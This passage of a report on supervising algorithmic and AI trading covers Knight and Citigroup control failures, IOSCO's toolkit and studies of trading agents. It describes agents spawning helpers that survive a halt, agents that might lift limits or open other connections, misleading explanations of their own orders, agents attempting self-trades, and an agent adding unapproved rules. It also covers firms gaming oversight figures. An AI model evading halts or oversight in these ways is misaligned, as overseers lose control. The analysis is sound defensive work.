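All nine signatures seem to have rested on the same internal reviews rather than on separate checks, and those reviews had serious problems. Knight's staff disagreed about whether some of the procedures required them to evaluate a control or merely to note that it existed. They also had to spend much of their time correcting the written description of the firm's systems. An early version left out a trading group that accounted for a significant share of Knight's orders. The firm was still adding important systems to the description in March 2012, and the chief executive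 knew that revisions were pending. The desk that had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 didn't appear in it until July 2012.

An outsider could have found some of these gaps without reading any code. They would ask for a list of every system that could send an order to the market, compare it with the written description, and ask who would stop each system if it went wrong, and how. Knight had no procedure for halting its router, so asking about that system should have revealed a serious gap.

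### Citigroup's falling scores

Citigroup's internal auditors were much more critical than Knight's reviewers. The trader who made the 2022 mistake worked on the Delta One desk, which trades products that closely track the prices of shares. The PRA's notice describes two audits of that desk and several of related areas:

| Date | What the auditors examined | Control effectiveness | Overall rating |
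|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Equities, market risk | 88% | Room for Improvement |
| June 2018 | Delta One desk | 79% | Room for Improvement |
| June 2018 | Electronic trading in equities | 78% | Limited Assurance |
| August 2020 | Two share trading desks in the US and UK | 66% | Limited Assurance |
| November 2020 | Electronic Execution desk | 67% | Limited Assurance |
| November 2020 | Delta One desk | 61% | Limited Assurance |
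| September 2021 | Electronic trading, monitoring and testing | Not given | Considerable Improvements Needed |
| September 2021 | Electronic trading, independent risk oversight | Not given | Considerable Improvements Needed |

The two scores for the Delta One desk match counts of the controls tested. In 2018 the auditors tested 19 controls and found four poorly designed, which leaves 15 of 19, or 79%. In 2020 they tested 31, and 61% corresponds to 19 of them. The score may have fallen partly because the auditors tested a longer, different list of controls in 2020.

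A count like this gives every control equal weight and can include only controls that exist. The desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. If the auditors in 2018 had counted that as a failure, the score would have fallen only from 79% to 75%. The score is a reasonable summary of how well the existing controls worked, but it doesn't measure how much the firm could lose.

Some of the written findings were far more useful than the scores. The August 2020 audit found that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in the order management system. Twenty-one months later, a trader overrode 646 soft blocks in that system at once. The June 2018 audit of electronic trading warned that, without fixes, Citigroup might be unable to monitor the use of its kill switch and the resumption of business afterwards.

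Other findings were too reassuring. In November 2020, despite the low score, the auditors concluded that staff on the Electronic Execution desk were monitoring breach alerts effectively. The same desk failed to pass on 284 alerts in 2022. Those were information alerts about large orders, so the auditors may have been looking at a different kind of alert.

The PRA had also warned Citigroup in November 2019 that the problems pointed to substantial weaknesses in its controls. A year later it singled out the lack of preventive controls, including pre-trade checks. In November 2021 it expressed "significant regulatory concern" and told the firm to commission an outside review of the technology behind its high-frequency trading.

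In March 2021 Citigroup gave the PRA a candid self-assessment, which the PRA had requested from it and other firms. Citigroup reported weaknesses against all 11 issues the PRA had raised and listed 59 actions to fix them. Ten months later the PRA sent detailed feedback, noting that the firm had not responded to some of its points, such as measuring how much it relied on manual controls instead of preventive ones. The $444 billion basket followed in May 2022.

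The PRA recognised progress at Citigroup in both 2020 and 2021. The firm fixed a significant majority of the issues from its audit and compliance reports by the end of May 2022, and kept the regulator informed throughout. The 2018 audit of the Delta One desk had already recorded an improving trend.

It would therefore be misleading to present the 88% and 79% as the final assessment before the disaster, because the paperwork already contained many adverse findings by 2020. An outsider reading an audit should check when each problem was found, when it was fixed and what a retest showed, and should ask which controls the auditors thought were missing.

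### IOSCO's questions for supervisors

In May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate almost all of the world's capital markets, published the *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), a non-binding guide to examining firms that use AI. IOSCO also issued part of the toolkit as a separate document for supervisors to use during inspections. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) lists the toolkit's four main areas: governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting. The toolkit includes sample questions for supervisors to ask firms.

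Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, described IOSCO's AI supervisory toolkit in the IA podcast *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026). The toolkit pairs its questions with sources that supervisors can check to see whether a firm's answers match what is happening. Nathanail expects firms to show that people have interacted with the system and that there is a way to "kill" it. Senior managers and directors must understand the system well enough to make decisions about it, and they can't pass their responsibility to a supplier.

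The toolkit also distinguishes four levels of human oversight, according to ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, a blog post from a software company that sells tools for this purpose:

- human-in-control: a person decides everything
- human-in-the-loop: a person approves each step before the AI goes ahead
- human-on-the-loop: the AI runs by itself while a person watches and can step in
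- human-out-of-the-loop: nobody reviews what the AI does in real time.

The company adds that supervisors should work out which level applies rather than take a firm's word for it. This is good advice, because a firm could easily describe the third level while operating at the fourth. The invented firm puts all its strategies at the third level, but they were at the fourth on the five public holidays when it had no qualified person on duty.

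IOSCO's supervisory toolkit covers inventories of AI systems, logs of what they did, and continuity plans for when they fail, according to XBRL's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026).

A supervisor visiting the invented firm could turn this general guidance into a few specific requests, whether or not its strategies use AI:

- Show me the last three times someone stopped or limited a strategy, with the venue's records.
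- Which strategies ran last night, and who could have stopped each one without phoning anyone?
- Choose one of those people and ask them to do it now.
- What did the board learn about the last failed drill, and what did it decide?

The third request takes the longest, and it's the only one that the firm can't answer with a document.

### An evidence file for the invented firm

The invented firm could put its main results on one page. The file should identify who tested each measure, because an auditor's report on a trader's response times is stronger evidence than the trader's own.

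| Measure and result | Source | Date | Tester | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified coverage: 98% of 3,500 trading hours; longest gap 14 hours | Rosters, logins, assessment records and access lists | Year to 30 September 2026 | Internal audit | No qualified person on five public holidays |
| Response time: 18 of 20 serious alarms acknowledged within 60 seconds; three led to halts, effective after 90, 110 and 170 seconds | Alarm console, order logs and venue records | Year to 30 September 2026 | Risk function; internal audit timed a sample again | Two alarms on public holidays unanswered for more than four hours |
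| Halt authority: 69 of 72 pairs of person and halt passed | Drop copies from both venues | 9 March 2026 | Outside auditor | Head of trading's login at venue B had expired (retested 10 March); night staff could not stop strategy 10, launched 9 February (retested 16 March) |
| Drills: one unannounced live drill failed, at 250 seconds against a target of 180; two later drills passed | Venue records, screen recordings and calls | 8 June, 15 June and 6 July 2026 | Outside observer | In the failed drill, 40 orders stayed at venue B after the trader reported that everything was clear |

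The exceptions column is the most useful because a reviewer can use it to check the other figures before visiting the firm. In this file, one of those figures fails the check.

From 9 February until 16 March, nobody on the night shift could stop strategy 10 without also stopping other strategies. This period included 25 trading days with seven night hours each, or 175 hours. If an hour counts as covered only when someone on duty can stop each strategy separately, the uncovered hours rise from 70 to 245, and coverage falls from 98% to 93%. If the firm counts those hours as covered because the night staff had a firm-wide halt, it should state that in the file.

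The reviewer can also compare the dates of the two unanswered alarms with the roster. If they came on two of the five uncovered holidays, the file is consistent. If they came on holidays when the roster shows a qualified person on duty, that person either wasn't there or didn't respond, and the reviewer should recheck how the firm counted coverage on the other days.

The firm should keep the raw records and definitions behind each row, as well as old versions of the file. Without the old versions, a failure recorded in March could be gone by September, and a reviewer could not tell that the night shift had ever lacked access.

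### How a firm can game the figures

The invented firm could improve several of these results without improving its oversight. It could reclassify the two unanswered alarms as minor, or raise its alarm thresholds so that staff had fewer alarms to answer. It could also run drills only in weeks when its best trader was working nights.

A reviewer can make this harder by choosing the dates, people and strategies to test, and by sampling the alarms the firm classed as minor. Some firms in the FCA's review already did something similar by re-examining a random sample of closed market abuse alerts.

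It also helps if the firm reports measures that are hard to make look good at the same time, such as the number of alarms and the number of faults that an exchange or a client noticed first. Raising the alarm thresholds reduces the first number but should increase the second.

Publishing the figures, or fining firms over them, would make firms more tempted to manipulate them. It could also discourage firms from testing at all. The invented firm's file contains a failed drill, three failed halts and two unanswered alarms. A firm that ran no tests could submit a file with no failures, but a supervisor should be much more worried about that firm.

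The PRA faulted Citigroup for not fixing known problems in time, and treated the firm's internal warnings as making the failures worse. That might tempt some managers not to record weaknesses, but a firm that never looked for problems would have breached its duty to test and monitor its systems. Supervisors could make the incentive to find and record problems clearer by promising leniency for failures that a firm found, reported and repaired quickly.

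### What the firm can keep secret

Parts of the evidence are sensitive. A list of everyone who can halt trading would help a criminal decide whose password to steal. If a rival learned the order rate that triggers a halt, it might try to provoke one. An inventory of what each algorithm is meant to do could reveal the firm's strategies.

These reasons justify not publishing the raw records, but they do little to justify withholding them from a supervisor or an auditor with a duty of confidentiality. If the firm is still concerned, the reviewer can read the most sensitive records on its premises and take away only notes.

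Clients and brokers usually have less power to insist on seeing evidence. The FCA's published review doesn't name the ten firms, so a client can't tell whether its own trading firm was among those with unclear ownership of controls. The regulator gave each firm individual feedback, which probably made the firms more willing to cooperate but left outsiders with little information to act on.

A reasonable compromise would be to give clients a shorter version of the evidence file. It could leave out names, passwords and thresholds, which clients don't need, and still show the coverage figure, the longest gap, the number of halts tested and the number that failed, the date of the last unannounced drill, and who observed it.

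### Checking more with few staff

Supervisors couldn't run a drill at every firm. Only a few of the authorities that IOSCO surveyed had any real-time monitoring, and most weren't using AI for monitoring. A separate survey of 49 jurisdictions found that skills and funding were still obstacles to better supervisory technology, according to Disruption Banking's *IOSCO publishes Report on Supervisory Technology (SupTech)* (2026).

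Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that agencies are now using AI to monitor exposures and communication. Such tools could help a supervisor compare thousands of log entries or find incidents missing from a firm's register, but they can't show whether the person on the night shift can stop a particular trading strategy.

Supervisors can also make firms pay for outside reviewers, as the SEC did with Knight and the PRA did with Citigroup. A reviewer who wants to be hired again may be tempted to go easy on the firm. To counter this, the SEC's settlement with Knight let SEC staff reject Knight's choice of consultant. It also required the consultant to send the report to the SEC and Knight at the same time, so Knight couldn't ask for changes to the final report before the SEC saw it. The review included Knight's procedures for responding to incidents.

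Supervisors can save a lot of time by choosing their tests carefully. Suppose a reviewer arrives at the invented firm on 9 March, when three of its 72 pairs of person and halt don't work, and has time to test ten. If the reviewer picks them at random, the chance of missing all three is:

(62 × 61 × 60) ÷ (72 × 71 × 70) ≈ 63%

The reviewer would more likely than not see ten passes and leave with a good impression of the firm. A better approach is to ask which strategy is newest and which shift has the fewest people, since access is most likely to be missing for new systems and on thin shifts. At this firm the answers are strategy 10 and the night shift. Only two people work that shift, so the reviewer needs just two tests to discover that neither of them can stop strategy 10.

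## What changes when an AI agent makes the trading decisions?

A test of strategy 10 on 9 March is good evidence about April only if the strategy has stayed much the same. With a fixed-rule algorithm, a reviewer can check this in the firm's record of software changes. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step instructions. It can rewrite its own trading rules every night if the firm allows it.

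### Do agents trade real money at large firms?

Large firms don't appear to let AI agents trade their money unsupervised. *AI in Trading*, a February 2026 review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body of market participants, drew on discussions with members and found no fully autonomous AI trading. Firms mostly use AI to supply inputs, such as price forecasts, to conventional trading systems, and some use it to choose venues or split orders. As far as FMSB knew, nobody was using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to trade directly.

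In June, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her source was the FMSB review, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

Press reports from November 2026 point the same way. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production. That could mean just summarising documents, the most common use among US brokers according to *GenAI*, a section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report. Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) doubted that agents would replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These traders have an interest in saying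 they won't be replaced soon, though they also know the work.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert describes FINRA's conversations with its member firms and lists agents that execute trades among the types the industry is beginning to explore. Some firms may already be using such agents without disclosing it, since a firm with a profitable agent would have good reason to keep it secret. The most detailed public evidence comes from small systems and simulations.

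### How agents weaken the four kinds of evidence

An agent that revises its own strategy mainly weakens the evidence from qualified coverage and drills. Suppose strategy 10 becomes an agent that revises itself every two weeks, and the invented firm needs a week to reassess the night staff after each revision. If their hours count only once they pass an assessment on the current version, half of their hours on strategy 10 are uncovered. Twelve monthly drills would each test a different version.

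An agent's reasons can also be hard to understand, which makes response times less predictable. The firm's existing rule gives a trader 15 seconds to explain a burst of orders before halting the strategy. If an agent placed the orders, the trader may never be able to explain them. They could ask the agent, but a fluent answer doesn't prove what produced the orders, and people tend to trust a computer's account too readily.

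FMSB expects that there will be practical limits to how well firms can explain complex models, and recommends that they focus on monitoring what the models do. The invented firm could therefore change its rule so that the trader halts the agent unless news or prices from an independent source explain the burst of orders.

If an agent can start other agents, a firm's tests of halt authority may be incomplete. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents may replicate and that oversight may become overloaded before people can intervene. The report covers agents in general, but the same problem can arise in trading. If strategy 10 starts five helpers with their own connections to the market, the firm has 30 more halts to test, because each of its six authorised people must be able to stop each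 helper. Stopping the original agent may leave all five helpers trading. The simplest precaution is to let agents start helpers for research but require a person to grant any new agent access to the market.

Faults that look like ordinary trades are probably the hardest problem. FMSB gives the hypothetical example of a market-making agent that learns from its own results. The agent doesn't account for the effect of its own orders on the price, so it treats the resulting move as a signal to trade, trades faster and pushes the price further. Every order might have a normal size and price. Staff would struggle to identify the first wrong order, so they couldn't say when to start measuring the response time.

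This also makes drills less informative. A looping strategy is fairly easy to recognise. If the firm's drills resemble only 30% of an agent's possible faults, instead of the 60% assumed earlier, the upper limit on its overall failure rate after twelve passes rises from 53% to about 77%. The firm should add drills in which the agent makes plausible trades that gradually build an unwanted position, and expect staff to take hours rather than seconds to notice.

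### Why the halt should act at the gateway

Telling an agent to stop relies on the system that may be faulty. The agent might misinterpret the instruction, finish its current plan first or stop without cancelling its orders.

A block at the firm's gateway acts on the orders, so it works whatever the agent does. FMSB likewise describes price, size and position limits as controls that sit outside the AI and check its output before it reaches the market. These controls work only if every order must pass through the gateway and the agent cannot raise its limits, lift a halt or open another connection.

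The firm can test this by giving the agent a harmless order to place, blocking the gateway and checking the venues' records to confirm that nothing arrived by another route. Someone should then try to lift the block with the agent's own login and confirm that the attempt fails.

Before blocking an agent, staff need to know whether it is protecting the firm's position with stop-losses, which are instructions to close a position once its loss reaches a set level. If the agent watches the price and sends the closing order itself, blocking all its orders removes that protection. Running stop-losses in separate software avoids this, but then the firm has to make sure that software is working.

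### Thirteen days without stop-losses

Hygentra AI, which sells trading agents, had separate software of this kind. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) analysed four of the company's agents, which traded mainly cryptocurrencies from 12 February to 27 August 2026. An AI model chose each trade's asset, direction, stop-loss and profit target, and an engine executed the trade. The agents closed 2,627 positions, of which 483 involved real orders on the Hyperliquid exchange and the rest were simulated at live prices.

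The agents appeared disciplined. Of the money they lost, 97.5% fell within the stop-losses they had declared when opening their positions. They also kept to the limit of five open positions in 23 of 24 trading runs.

But from 13 to 25 August, the engine carried out no stop-losses or profit targets because a configuration flag had disabled both during an infrastructure migration. The agents were placing real orders at the time, and Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on two of those days. The stop-loss and target logic should have handled 30 positions that were instead closed by routines for reconciling the company's records with the exchange's.

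The company attributes the outage to a human change to its infrastructure, not to the agents. Testing how well the AI model chose its trades would not have revealed the problem. The results wouldn't have revealed it either. The 30 trades made money overall for at least two of the agents, so a firm that looked only at profits might have concluded that August was going well. Without those trades, one agent's summed returns fall from +37.0 to +29.6 percentage points, and another's from +9.9 to −4.7.

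The firm therefore needs direct evidence that its controls are switched on. It could open a tiny position every morning with a stop-loss close to the market price, and raise an alarm if the position stays open after the price passes that level. It should also require someone to approve switching off a control, and the control should come back on automatically after a set time. If the flag had expired after four hours, the outage would have lasted an afternoon.

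Hygentra has a commercial interest in showing that its agents follow rules, and most of the trades were simulated. Its account of the outage is more credible than the headline figures because the outage reflects badly on the company.

### When zero alerts is not good news

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, tested controls on AI agents in a simulated market. They generated the background price movements in advance so they could run an agent with and without a control under the same conditions. Two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, traded in 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each. Once a minute, the model received the order book and its own results and chose its next orders. It had to either buy 40 lots cheaply or act as a market maker, offering to both buy and sell.

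The researchers compared sessions with no automatic gate to sessions with either a simple gate or a stricter one. The simple gate rejected orders that were too large, spread the agent's orders over too many prices, or would trade against the agent's own waiting orders. The stricter gate also capped the total size of the agent's waiting orders on each side of the market. In some sessions, the researchers added a one-sentence reminder about conduct to the model's instructions.

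Every conduct alert came from a market-making session in which the agent traded with itself. The table shows Sonnet's results for that task.

| Instructions | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Task only | Stricter gate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Task and reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Task and reminder | Stricter gate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

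The two zeros don't show whether the agent improved, because the gate rejected every order that would have made the agent trade with itself, so that alert could never occur. Sonnet still tried to place 16 such orders. A firm that reports "no alerts since we installed the gate" has shown that the gate works, but a reviewer should also ask for the number and type of rejected orders.

The gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. Most of the 89 rejections came from the limit on how many prices the agent could use, and only nine came from the cap on total size. A firm that wanted to recover some of the lost trading would therefore know to examine the limit on the number of prices first.

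The reminder was less dependable than the gate. It reduced Sonnet's alerts but did not eliminate them, and it made Haiku trade less without detectably reducing its alerts. Separate tests with search programs also found trading patterns that the alert rules did not flag.

Nandi and colleagues say their simulator can't show how an agent will behave in a live market, whether its conduct is legal, or how accurate the alerts would be in real trading. The simulated market had one instrument and one account under test, with no communication delays, no other venues and no rivals adapting to the agent. Both models came from the same company. The gates also worked without human help, so the results are not evidence that a night trader would notice a fault or stop it in time.

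### A person who could refuse

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent of the same name that provides some evidence about what people add. The agent ran on a paper account, which uses live market prices but no real money. A second account mirrored Zhang's real holdings but never sent orders. Each night the agent reviewed the day's trading and could propose changes to its strategies. It could change a strategy's rules and the reasoning behind them, but not switch the strategy on or off or give it more freedom to trade without approval.

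From 11 to 27 August 2026, Zhang had to approve every revision. For the next five weeks, revisions from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed checks by ordinary software. Revisions that the agent proposed in chats with Zhang still needed approval.

| Period | Source of the revisions | Approval | Proposed | Applied | Vetoed | Replaced by a newer draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
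| 11–27 August | Nightly review | Software checks and Zhang | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 27 August–2 October | Nightly review | Software checks only | 56 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 August–2 October | Chat | Software checks and Zhang | 57 | 53 | 1 | 3 |

All three vetoes among the 119 proposed revisions came from Zhang, and the software checks rejected none. The checks confirmed, for example, that a revision was based on the current version of the strategy, but could not determine whether the revision was a good idea.

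The two proposals Zhang vetoed in the nightly review show the difference. After semiconductor shares rose, the agent proposed buying near the new price. Its argument was coherent and the proposals broke no rule, but Zhang thought the industry was cyclical and that it was better to wait for prices to fall. He may have been wrong, but no check on the format or size of the change could have blocked the proposals for that reason.

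The agent also found a units error in a strategy that was supposed to limit its purchases as its share of the portfolio grew. The limits were in percentages but the portfolio shares were in decimals, so a limit of 12 could never take effect when the largest possible share was 1. The agent proposed a correction, and Zhang approved it.

After the nightly revisions became automatic, Zhang kept reviewing them, but only after they had taken effect. The agent added 19 rules without his approval, and he removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. He might have had other reasons for removing them, so this doesn't prove that 11 rules were bad. But a rule that a person would have refused could have influenced trades for a week.

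The 56 automatic revisions affected 20 strategies in five weeks. That averages about one revision per strategy every 13 days, which is also close to the hypothetical two weeks.

AllPath had a circuit breaker that would restore human approval if the account lost too much of its value. The breaker never tripped, so it was never tested in use. Zhang acknowledges this, and a firm whose breaker has never tripped should too. The firm could test its breaker by temporarily lowering the threshold until an ordinary loss trips it, then checking that the next revision waits for human approval.

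Some of AllPath's most serious problems had nothing to do with the agent's judgement. Four strategies went unmonitored for days, with their stop-losses inactive, because the system still classed them as drafts. Every screen showed them as normal. In another incident, the system recorded an order as submitted even though the broker's reply contained no order number. This used up five rules on trades that never happened. Zhang found both problems himself, which is a reason to give people an accurate display as well as a halt button.

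The study covers less than eight weeks, one agent and one person, Zhang, who also wrote the paper. The market changed between the two periods, so the study can't show which arrangement was safer. Zhang had no money at risk in the paper-trading account, and might have reviewed the proposals differently if he had.

### Should a person approve every action?

Breeden argues that it is "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person in the loop for everything agents do, in payments as well as trading. For example, if a strategy sends ten orders a second and a person needs five seconds to consider each one, the firm would need 50 people approving orders continuously. They would probably soon stop reading the orders, as Citigroup's trader seems to have done with the 711 warnings.

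Similarly, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that it was more important to retain overall accountability, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

FINRA is less prescriptive. Its 2026 report is the first in which AI agents are a focus, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed their authority, and that their reasoning can be difficult to trace. But it leaves firms to consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. FINRA's existing rules apply to AI as they do to other technology, and the 2026 report adds no requirement that a person approve each order.

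FINRA suggests that firms using generative AI consider keeping logs of a model's instructions and outputs, and a record of which version they used and when. These records are particularly useful as evidence because a reviewer could use them to check whether the agent that passed a drill in June was still the one trading in September.

FMSB wants each agent to have a named owner of its code and a named business owner responsible for its use and risks, both with alerts and the means to intervene. It currently sees no clear need for separate rules on AI, because existing controls already manage many of the risks. Its members would have to comply with any new rules, so they have an interest in that conclusion. FMSB accepts that a highly autonomous agent would raise difficult questions about how to test it and whether its controls were adequate. Breeden is less confident in the current framework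 and thinks more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be necessary.

Human approval is most useful when decisions are infrequent and hard to reverse. Requiring approval for a strategy revision lets a person object to its reasoning before it costs money, as Zhang did. It also keeps staff familiar with the current strategy, which helps them recognise a fault later. Zhang's decisions in the first period took a median of 8.8 hours, and one took more than three days over a weekend. Such delays are far too long for an order but tolerable for many strategy changes.

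Accountability combined with hard limits works at the speed of trading and doesn't depend on anyone reading thousands of orders. But accountability mostly takes effect after the damage. Knight's chief executive was accountable for the firm's controls in 2012, and that did not stop its faulty order router. A named owner also needs a tested way to halt trading, and limits tight enough to leave time to use it.

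A firm can use both. The invented firm could let its agent send orders freely within the gateway's limits, but require a person to approve new strategies, wider limits and new agents with market access. The agent could put smaller revisions into effect overnight, but trade on them at a tenth of the normal size until someone approves them. This would let the agent adapt quickly while limiting the losses a bad rule could cause before anyone reads it.

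Neither approach deals with agents at different firms that react in the same way. If a hundred agents sell on the same signal, each could stay within its limits while the market collapses, and no firm's staff would see a fault in their own system. Breeden is concerned about this kind of amplification, and the Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub to simulate what might cause it. She suggests such work could explore circuit breakers or kill switches that limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

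A market-wide switch would also stop healthy firms, including those trying to reduce their risk. Whoever controlled it would have to decide quickly whether a fall in prices came from faulty agents or from bad news. In 2005 the Tokyo exchange took more than nine minutes to make a much easier decision about one stock.
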